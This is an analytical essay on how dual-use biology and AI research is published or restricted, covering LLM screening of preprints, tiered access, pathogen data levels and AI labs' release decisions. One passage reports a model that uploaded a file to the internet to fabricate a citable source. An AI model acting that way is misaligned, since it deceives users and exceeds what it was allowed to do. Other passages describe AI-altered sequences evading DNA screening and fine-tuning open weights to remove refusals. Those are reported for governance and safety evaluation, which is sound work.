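GPT-4.1 often gave different answers on repeated runs. The team measured agreement between runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.8, and nine fell below 0.67. Agreement was lowest for ways to synthesise or acquire an agent (0.33) and for details relevant to weapons (0.40), which are probably the most important criteria to get right.

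A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the filtered papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. Nearly all of GPT-4.1's scores in the team's chart are below 1, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.16, so the team may have calculated that average differently. The paper also uses two sets of names for its nine DURC categories. The sixth is "altered tissue tropism" (a change in which tissues a microbe infects) in one table and "immune evasion" in another.

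Sharma and colleagues didn't do the most important check, which is to have experts read a large sample of the papers and compare their judgements with the model's, so nobody knows the error rate. They acknowledge this and plan to do it. They say they are releasing their scores and instructions, which would let others try it too.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate screen would produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous papers are rare. If they were as common among preprints as flagged papers were at the Nature Publishing Group, about 20 of the 52,713 preprints would be dangerous. A screen that caught 95% of dangerous papers and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless ones would then flag about 19 dangerous papers and 527 harmless ones. Both percentages are invented and probably generous.

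| Invented screen | Dangerous papers | Harmless papers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 527 |
| Passed | 1 | 52,166 |
| Total | 20 | 52,693 |

Of the 546 flagged papers, 19 (about 3.5%) are dangerous. If editors at the Nature group had missed nine out of ten such papers, there would be 200 dangerous preprints instead of 20, and about 27% of the papers the same screen flagged would be dangerous.

The invented screen happens to flag almost the same number of papers as the 548 projected from the study. The number of flags in the study is therefore as compatible with a screen that catches nearly every dangerous paper as with one that catches none, since 548 false alarms would still be only about 1% of the harmless papers.

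This is a strong argument against letting software reject papers. In the example, the software would block about 28 harmless papers for every dangerous one, and many of the harmless ones would be about the viruses that doctors most need to understand in an outbreak.

The argument against using software to pick papers for human review is much weaker. The 548 flags over two years amount to about five a week, which a few specialists could probably manage. Sharma and colleagues propose something similar for university safety committees, where a high score would move a project up the queue for expert review. Reviewers would have to remember that a flagged paper is probably harmless and that the software may miss dangerous ones.

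### Why reviewers disagree

Human review has problems too. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, described one case to the workshop. Twist and Microsoft had found that AI tools could alter protein sequences enough to get past some of the software that checks DNA orders for dangerous material. Publishing the result would help other companies fix the weakness but could also alert attackers to it. Reviewers discussed the draft at length before it was published.

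The National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025) reports two lessons that Diggans drew. The reviewers' opinions varied widely, each reflecting the reviewer's own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers also tended to have the most influence, because the process involved removing information until everyone was satisfied. In effect, every reviewer had a veto, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

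Reviewers also have little chance to learn whether they are consistently too cautious or not cautious enough. Diggans pointed out that nobody can make the proteins in a laboratory to test whether they would be good weapons.

Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of proteins, had a better experience with outside reviewers, who agreed fairly easily on whether the company should release a model. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks and ignore imagined ones. The reviewers also worked from set criteria, such as whether the model lowered barriers to misuse.

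The two cases differ too much for a fair comparison. Twist's reviewers were considering a paper about a security weakness, while EvolutionaryScale's were considering a research tool from which the company had already removed a great deal of data on viruses. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. An instruction to consider only immediate risks makes agreement easier by excluding some of the hardest questions, including what a published result might allow once better tools exist. Several workshop participants thought reviewers should consider that question.

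### Would agreed hazard categories help?

Diggans wants reviewers to share a vocabulary and categories for information hazards, so that people "don't talk past each other". Other participants suggested a common definition of risk, a list of "capabilities of concern", and examples of computational research that is or isn't safe to release. Reviewers could use a few yes-or-no questions to pass most papers quickly and select the rest for closer review.

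Asking reviewers separate questions about novelty, the skill required and the possible harm would probably help with some disagreements. If one reviewer calls the virologists' list dangerous because it is new, and another calls it safe because few people could use it, they may agree on every fact. By comparing their answers to each question, they could see where they really differ.

But a list of subjects isn't enough. Reviewers could easily place the virologists' list in the Fink report's category for changes in the species a microbe can infect, but they would still have to decide how specific the list is and how much it would help someone. The Sharma study gives a small reason to doubt that they would do this consistently, because GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent answers even with written definitions and a scoring guide. People might do better, and a journal could easily test this by giving the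 same 50 old manuscripts to two groups of reviewers, only one of which had the categories, and comparing how well the members of each group agreed.

Even with shared categories, the most cautious reviewer would still determine the result if a journal kept deleting material until nobody objected. The journal would also need a different decision rule, such as a majority vote or letting an editor decide after hearing the objections.

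Worked examples may be more useful than definitions, but reviewers rarely publish their reasons. Smith and Sandbrink point out that explaining why research is dangerous can show someone how to misuse it. Editors could start by explaining the decisions on the H5N1 and horsepox papers. Those papers have been public for years, so the explanations would give an attacker little new information.

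## What lies between full publication and secrecy?

An editor who thinks the virologists' list of mutations is too dangerous to print doesn't have to reject the paper. The journal could print the paper without the list, hold it until a vaccine is ready, or have someone send the list to the laboratories that need it. The editor of *Science* wanted the last option for the H5N1 papers in 2011, but nobody could make it work. The journal tried it with a different paper in 2025.

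### What a team can release

A project produces more than an article, and the team can make a separate decision about each part.

| Part | In the virologists' case | What other people lose if the team withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Some mutations let the virus attach to human cells | Warning that there is something to prepare for |
| Method | How the team tested the mutations | The means to repeat the experiment |
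| Data | The list and the measurements behind it | The means to check farm samples or the team's analysis |
| Code | The programs that analysed the measurements | An easy way to find errors |
| Model weights | An AI model trained on the measurements | The chance to study or adapt the model |
| Physical material | Samples of the altered protein | Time, since they must make their own |

Withholding one part of a study may achieve little if another part reveals it. A model trained on the virologists' measurements could probably predict many of them, so it would make no sense to withhold the data but publish the model's weights. Even the claim that an experiment worked can be sensitive, as it was with the synthesis of horsepox virus.

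### Ways of holding something back

The simplest option is for the team to publish everything, but later, so that defenders have time to prepare. Delay helps only if somebody is working on a defence, and it fails if another laboratory publishes first.

Redaction means publishing a paper without its dangerous details. Other scientists then can't fully reproduce the result, and the details stay secret only if readers can't work them out. If the virologists wrote that a few mutations were enough but didn't name them, a good flu laboratory would know that the mutations were worth looking for. AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate restricted biological tools from published papers and open-source software, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

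In a staged release, the team publishes in steps and watches for misuse between them. Richard Sever, co-founder of bioRxiv, recommended something like this at the National Academies workshop. Staged release works best when misuse appears quickly. Spam from a language model would turn up within weeks, but the first sign that someone had misused the virologists' list might be an outbreak. Some products are also hard to release in steps. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave the example of a biological design system, which a person either can or can't use.

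Structured access lets people use something without receiving a copy. Toby Shevlane argued for it in 2022. The developer keeps an AI model on its own computers, and users send requests through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The developer can monitor use, refuse dangerous requests and cut off anyone who abuses the model.

Scientists use a similar arrangement, called a trusted research environment, for confidential data. In England, for example, OpenSAFELY lets researchers run their programs on patients' health records without taking the records away, and it releases only results that pass a check. Both arrangements fail if hackers get into the host's computers, or if users can reconstruct the hidden material from the answers they receive. Outside scientists can also test a model through an API but can't examine its internal workings.

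Tiered access sorts material by risk and sets stricter requirements for users at each higher tier. A repository might let anyone download the lowest tier and keep the highest in a trusted research environment. The weak point is the people who sort the material and judge the applicants. Even honest reviewers may favour applicants from institutions they know.

Leaks also become more likely as more people hold copies. Suppose each approved user has a 0.2% chance per year of leaking the material through carelessness, theft or malice. If ten people have copies, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. With 100 people it is about 86%. The 0.2% is invented, and the calculation assumes leaks are independent, but it shows why careful vetting can't protect a file that hundreds of people need. Structured access avoids most of this problem because the users have no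 copies to leak.

### A proposal for pathogen data

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues propose that governments and funders limit access to a narrow set of viral pathogen data that could make AI models more useful for building weapons. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) mistakenly attributes the framework to a much larger group and says more than 100 researchers endorsed it. Those researchers had endorsed an earlier appeal, which followed a conference on the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Four of the *Science* article's 12 authors joined that appeal. The appeal called for controls on access to data, so its supporters back the principle but not necessarily this version of it.

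Six of the 12 also worked on a companion paper with more detail. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, divide data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | New data it would cover | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
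| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts, survive outside them or escape detection | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Data on how viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment and couldn't take away a model they had trained on the most hazardous data. Existing data would stay as it is.

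Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Its members would include experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Before collecting data, the lead scientist would assign it a level. A local or regional committee would review that choice by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board itself would review the most worrying experiments. The rules would also cover privately funded scientists, which most American research oversight does not do.

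It is less clear who would decide whether a particular scientist gets access. Researchers and their institutions would sign agreements with the secure environments, and applicants would have a right to a quick answer and an appeal. Those rights are a response to experience at NIH, where employees sit on committees that screen requests for human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that requests can take months, that scientists have complained of arbitrary or obscure decisions, and that appeals are difficult or impossible.

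The virologists' measurements could be hard to assign to a level. If they studied only the virus's surface protein, their project probably fell outside the 2026 American policy on dangerous research, but the data could fall under this proposal. Level 2 includes measurements of how well a virus attaches to human or animal tissue, while levels 3 and 4 include measurements of how viral proteins attach to the receptors that matter for spread between people. Data on a mutation that helps bird flu attach to human cells could plausibly belong at any of these levels, which have very different controls. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary and want the Board to name specific virus families, data types and quantities.

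*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, an earlier paper by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, argues that tests of AI models should look for dangerous capabilities rather than rely on lists of pathogens, because lists adapt badly to new technology and can create false confidence. It acknowledges that lists make rules easier to follow. The data levels are a compromise because they use both virus families and properties such as transmissibility.

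The proposed rules might also not cover a short list of mutations, because they concern data for training AI models, for which quantity matters. The Board could therefore restrict access to thousands of measurements while the journal published the few mutations a human attacker would want.

### Would restricting the data work?

There is some evidence that leaving viruses out of an AI model's training data makes the model less capable on tasks involving viruses. ESM3, a model of proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses after its developers left out viral proteins. Evo 2, a model of DNA whose developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses.

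Several researchers behind the companion paper then trained Evo 2 further on human viruses. The model became better at predicting sequences from human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This supports the claim that data matters, but it also shows that leaving data out of an open model is weak protection while the data is still public. The proposal wouldn't stop anyone from repeating this training, because it doesn't restrict existing data.

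The case for the proposal therefore depends on data that nobody has collected yet, especially measurements that link changes in a virus's genes to changes in its behavior. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models will need such measurements because genes alone are a poor guide to how a virus behaves. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this approach worked well enough. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review article, cites experts who doubt that excluding pathogen data would have much effect, since design methods often use unrelated or widely available data.

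The strongest practical objection is to level 1, which is much broader than the other levels. It could cover every new genome from a virus that infects an animal or a plant, yet the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. *Big data or bust* had earlier proposed a tiered plan that put the genomes in the public domain and restricted only sensitive accompanying information, such as details that might identify patients.

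Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. But laboratories share sequences partly to find out whether an outbreak has started, so an exception that begins only after officials recognise the outbreak may come too late. The proposal would be easier to defend if public-health laboratories had automatic access at Level 1, or if the Board dropped Level 1 and kept the controls on the higher levels.

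### The DNA-screening paper

The other example is the paper by Microsoft, Twist Bioscience and others on how AI-altered sequences could get past the software that checks DNA orders. *When AI Meets Biology*, by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, describes how the team handled the discovery. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* lists a first technical report dated 27 October 2023. He and his colleagues brought the work to a workshop that month. According to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council advised them there not to distribute the paper.

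The team copied the way software companies deal with a newly discovered flaw. It worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity groups to develop tests and fixes. By the time it published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, Horvitz writes, companies had widely adopted the fixes.

To keep the secret, the team had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal, who worked on the fix at the research company RTX BBN, explains in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* that the team thought anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to include. This applies the idea of counterfactual possession to individuals. It is a sensible way to judge how much a person would learn, but not whether that person is trustworthy.

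The team gave the most sensitive data and code behind the *Science* article to IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, which sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants for access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee considers the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Under the arrangement, material can be released when the risk falls, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the arrangement.

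Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. Tiered access is a clear improvement on the redactions that the advisory board recommended for H5N1, because a scientist who needs the missing details knows where to apply. But depending on the agreement, someone who finds an error may not be able to publish all the evidence. One of the paper's authors also works for IBBIS, so a critic has to ask a co-author's employer for the data. IBBIS could answer doubts about its independence by publishing how many requests it refuses and why.

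The first half of the method worked because companies could update their software, but a software update can't protect against a new flu. The virologists could still use the second half by placing their list of mutations with an organisation like IBBIS. The problem would then be that many farm laboratories need the list, and each approved laboratory would hold a copy. Laboratories could instead upload their sequences to a service that reports whether any of the mutations is present, although someone could try to reconstruct the list by submitting many invented sequences.

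### Few biological AI tools have safeguards

Most developers of biological AI tools use none of these methods. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. It also reports that 23% of the most capable tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open.

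The two figures for the most capable tools appear to come from an index that RAND produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index gave 13 of 57 leading tools (23%) its highest rating for concern. Eight of 13 is 61.5%, so the widely repeated percentage seems to describe eight tools, and reclassifying one would change it by nearly eight points.

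The 3% would be about 11 tools out of 375, and probably comes from Epoch AI, which tracks AI models. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* describes a database of more than 360 biological models, which is close to 375 but doesn't confirm the figure. Epoch AI uses tiered access for this survey. The database is free to download, but *Biology AI Models Documentation* tells readers to request access to the data on safeguards, so checking the 3% takes some effort.

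The figure may also be out of date. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a newer database of 1,196 models, which covers more categories of model and includes releases since September 2024.

A low percentage isn't necessarily alarming, since most biological tools can't do much harm and don't need safeguards. The eight open tools are a better reason to worry. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND said she is more concerned about open tools, including those from universities, because drug companies already restrict access to much of their data and many of their tools.

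*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a managed-access system for developers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) explains that the system has four risk levels, with checks ranging from none for harmless tools to project documents and institutional oversight for the riskiest. NTI, the non-profit security organisation that published the framework, plans to define the levels more clearly and help build a demonstration platform.

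*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* supports the framework but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it. Promotion committees have only recently begun to reward open-source software, and few would give the same credit for a tool behind an access check. The laboratory would also have to pay to keep the service running, whereas posting the weights costs almost nothing. Funders could change this by paying for the hosting and counting a controlled release as a research output.

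### Who loses access?

Access checks are easiest to pass for scientists at well-known institutions in rich countries. A biologist at a small university in a poor country may have no office to sign a data agreement and no money for a secure service, and someone with no institution may not be able to apply at all. These people may also be closest to the next outbreak. Jassi Pannu, who helped write the data proposal, told Axios, "Legitimate researchers should have access." But it is difficult for researchers without a famous employer to prove that they are legitimate.

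The proposed remedies deal mainly with cost and delay. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building a secure platform that small laboratories could use, with fees to support its running costs. Carter and Butchello make fair access one of their two basic principles and recommend APIs partly because they can widen access. That is plausible, since users can send requests to someone else's powerful computers without having their own. Deadlines and appeals would help applicants who face a slow or biased committee.

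These measures do little for scientists with no institution, because the stricter tiers rely on institutions to supervise their staff. A platform funded by Congress might not offer foreigners cheap access either. Letting an established scientist or a regional body vouch for applicants could partly address these problems, although it would favour people with connections.

Access controls can also exclude people for political reasons. Peter Suber, an open-access advocate, drew attention to a December 2025 NIH proposal that would put more human-subject data under controlled access and block researchers in countries such as China, Iran and Venezuela. Once a system for controlling access exists, a government can use it for purposes its designers didn't intend. This is a good reason to keep the restricted tiers small and let a body outside the government's direct control make the access decisions.

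### Opening later

Participants in the National Academies workshop discussed starting with limited access and widening it as reviewers learned more about the risk. Sever thought the rule "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" could apply to computational biology. Michael Imperiale went further and questioned whether complete openness should still be the default, because dangerous work has become cheaper and more people can do it.

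A team can release restricted material later but can rarely withdraw what it has released, which is the argument for restricting access at first. A developer can shut down an API, but users keep what they have already learned from it. For data that is already public, Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad suggested attaching a warning to the record. This might help honest readers, but it would also direct anyone intending misuse to the file.

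This doesn't justify closing everything that might conceivably be dangerous, since a natural outbreak could begin while the virologists are withholding their list. Material can also stay closed long after secrecy has stopped serving a purpose, as the British work on public-key cryptography did.

A team that can't judge the danger of a result should usually begin by limiting access if the result is one of the few that could contribute to a pandemic, provided that people working on defences can get access quickly. The European rule requires the team to give a reason for closing its data. For dangerous research, the team should also have to name a date, or an event such as the approval of a vaccine, when someone else will check whether the reason still holds.

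## How do AI laboratories decide what to publish?

The largest AI companies pay for their own research and sell the products that come out of it. They don't need permission from a funder or a journal to withhold a finding, and withholding it may give them an advantage over competitors, whereas a university team that does so usually gives up the credit. When a company gives safety as its reason for withholding something, outsiders must judge whether that was the real reason, mostly from what the company has chosen to publish.

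### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

AI researchers used to publish most of their work openly. Whittlestone and Ovadya mention protests against a new subscription journal and note that many leading conferences had begun to demand code and data. But most teams did not release everything others would need to repeat their work, often for practical or commercial reasons.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English, and published a paper and a small version of the model. It withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news and fake product reviews. Over the next nine months it released progressively larger versions. When it published the full model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

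Many prominent researchers objected. Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to attract publicity. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he changed his argument when his own team published a similar model. He then accepted that there were dangers but said they were a reason for openness, because researchers needed the tools to build defences.

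Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version, to show that an attacker could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. The students showed that OpenAI couldn't keep such a model from skilled people for long. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 could still have been useful, because anyone who couldn't build the model had to wait for somebody to publish it.

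When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published test results and a long account of the risks in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), but withheld details of the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. It cited competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected this to change. OpenAI also said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these reasons against the scientific value of openness.

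OpenAI held back the finished GPT-2 model but published enough for two students to rebuild it. It later let anyone pay to use GPT-4 but did not disclose how it had made the model. Most leading companies now release their best models this way.

### What the laboratories publish now

Capability transparency means disclosing what a system can do, as distinct from how to build it. The main document for this is the system card, which a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, the tests for dangerous behaviour and the safeguards. Some companies keep revising the card after release. The card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, includes a dated list of changes. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) recorded there that it had updated some tests of the model's behaviour and added the new results to an appendix. Readers can therefore see when the evidence changed, but OpenAI still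 chooses what goes into the card.

A company can also release a model without such a document. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a short report later that month. Safety concerns are unlikely to explain the delay, because the report was meant to inform the public about the model's safety.

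In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports of misaligned behaviour, in which a model did something its developer or user didn't want. *Financial Express' Self-generated prompts & deception* explains that OpenAI had planned to collect several cases before publishing, but decided to report them sooner, even if it hadn't fully corrected the problem. In one case, a user asked a model for a list of large lakes. The model found the answer by running a program, then uploaded a file to the internet so that it would have something to cite. A reasonable argument for publishing before finding a fix is that other developers may soon meet the same problem in their own models.

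In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of research papers, making them harder to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes passages from the report that describe a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers today. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and GPT-2 and most later language models use it. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the laboratory stopped some papers entirely, including comparisons that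 made Gemini look worse than its competitors.

All these articles repeat the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm it independently. The report's claim that the rules changed is still fairly strong, because seven people described the change and, according to a blog post by Berkowitz, DeepMind defended the new process instead of denying it. DeepMind said that researchers now learn early which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The claim about unflattering comparisons is harder to verify, because outsiders have no list of the papers that DeepMind stopped. The number of published papers doesn't help much to verify it, since a laboratory could publish hundreds of papers and withhold the ten most important.

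The reported rules also differ from the policy Google described in 2019, which Whittlestone and Ovadya quote. Google said it reviewed research for the risk of abuse, considering the size of the benefits and harms, how unusual the work was and how the harm could be reduced. None of these factors would explain embargoing a paper because it was "strategic".

### Three decisions in 2026

| | Claude Mythos Preview, April | GPT-6 Astra, September | 722 mathematics manuscripts, October |
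|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The system card and details of some software flaws | A version with limited cyber functions, and the system card | The manuscripts and many computer-checked proofs |
| Closed | The model, except to selected organisations | The strongest cyber functions, except to a small group of testers | The model, its name and the prompts |
| Stated reason | Attackers could use it to break into computers | The same | OpenAI is working on a responsible release of the model |
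| Who could check | The selected organisations and the UK AI Security Institute | Any user for the public version; chosen testers for the rest | Any mathematician for the proofs; no outsider for how the model found them |

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access only to several dozen organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. This is structured access, and Anthropic also chose users who could improve everyone's defences.

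Most of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic couldn't publish the evidence for its claim. It published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and any change to the document produces a different code. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the original description, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. A company can therefore prove later what it knew without revealing it now. But readers can't verify that the undisclosed flaws are serious until Anthropic releases the documents, and the hashes don't show whether keeping the whole model closed was necessary.

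Anthropic also published some research done with the restricted model. In late July it announced weaknesses in cryptography that the model had found. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the company had spent $100,000 on running the model. Cryptographers could examine the weaknesses even though most of them couldn't use the model.

OpenAI's decision about its model Astra took about four weeks. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "critical", a level of danger in its safety framework. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, and said it wanted to be open with the public and security experts. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level. Astra could find unknown flaws in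 many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Two days later, in its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI described Astra as the most capable model it had released broadly. The first users were organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get access within days, while the strongest cyber functions would remain limited to a small group of trusted testers.

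OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also mistake legitimate work for misuse, even when the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users may be asked to review a flagged action, but a flagged task sent through the API stops.

Lipton's suspicion about GPT-2 applies to both of these models, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful it is. But publicity alone is a poor explanation for Astra, because OpenAI slowed the release of its most important product and accepted that the safeguards would annoy some paying customers. The restriction also closely fits the stated danger, since OpenAI limits the part of the model that would help an attacker and sells the rest. Anthropic's wider restriction is harder to judge. The company gave up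 sales to the general public, but a restricted release also suits a company that doesn't have enough computers to serve everyone.

### The mathematics manuscripts

In the third case OpenAI published the results and kept the model closed, as it had done before. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which used an early version of Astra, came out at the start of August, about five weeks before OpenAI released Astra. Willison noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

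In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a form of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The Next Web pointed out at the time that OpenAI had described the result on a press call before publishing the proof. OpenAI also said that an internal model had solved more than 100 other open problems, but did not name them.

OpenAI then asked several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its members are unpaid, and it says it has no power over any company's decisions. More than 600 people answered its request for opinions. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asks companies to publish significant results as soon as possible, in a repository that no AI laboratory controls. It asks them to include the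 model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to explain how they chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve. The group would prefer companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the groups. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that it didn't name the model or publish the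 prompts. It also gave no computing times for individual problems. OpenAI put the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository and said it was looking for a place run by the mathematical community to host them.

Outsiders began checking immediately. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. For some of the rest, OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether the result is new or important. Some of the papers are very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians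 in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of its writer said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one of them straight in the bin.

Mathematicians can't check what OpenAI says about how the model works, including its claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat that claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI did give some idea of how often the model failed, which it hadn't done in August. It attempted 4,000 problems and published roughly one group of results for every 11.

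OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly, but it hasn't given a date. A model that good at mathematics may well have dangerous abilities, so safety is a plausible reason for keeping it closed. Safety is a much weaker reason for keeping the prompts secret. A request to prove a theorem about prime numbers would be little use to an attacker, especially one without the model, but a competitor might learn something from how OpenAI worded it.

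Later that month OpenAI let outsiders make some of the decisions. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it announced three more results and described its manuscripts as a kind of raw research data. It published the mathematics result immediately. A group of experts planned to publish the computer science proof and write their own explanations. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that the group includes the scientists who proposed the hypothesis that the model has purportedly disproved. The experts on the physics result decided to write their own account before releasing the AI's material. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* adds that they are unpaid and free to publish their conclusions.

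The physics material was kept closed for a while because outside experts wanted time to understand it. This is a good example of a developer giving up control over a release, but doing so was easy for OpenAI because it had little commercial reason to care when the physicists published.

### Why some developers publish the weights

Developers who publish their models' weights have commercial reasons too. In a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta listed much the same benefits of open models as Kapoor and colleagues had. He also pointed out that Meta, unlike some competitors, didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that closed models give only a temporary advantage and that a company's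 real strength is what its staff have learned.

OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so testing only the version planned for release would have missed much of the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe trying to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before its release. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges in which it could write and run code.

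The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" level of danger in both fields. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models, but not a large advance on them. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for publishing the weights.

This is much better evidence than a test of whether the model refuses bad requests. It also measures marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, though small increases in risk from a series of open models could still add up. But OpenAI was testing its own product with its own training methods, and somebody may later find a better way to retrain it. Outsiders can repeat the study because they have the weights, but if they find a danger, it will be too late to change the decision to release them.

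### How long does closure last?

A company that keeps its weights closed can't stop others from building an open model that is just as good. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks and warned against generalising from this result. The warning is sensible because an open model could catch up on short hacking exercises while remaining much worse at long attacks or at biology.

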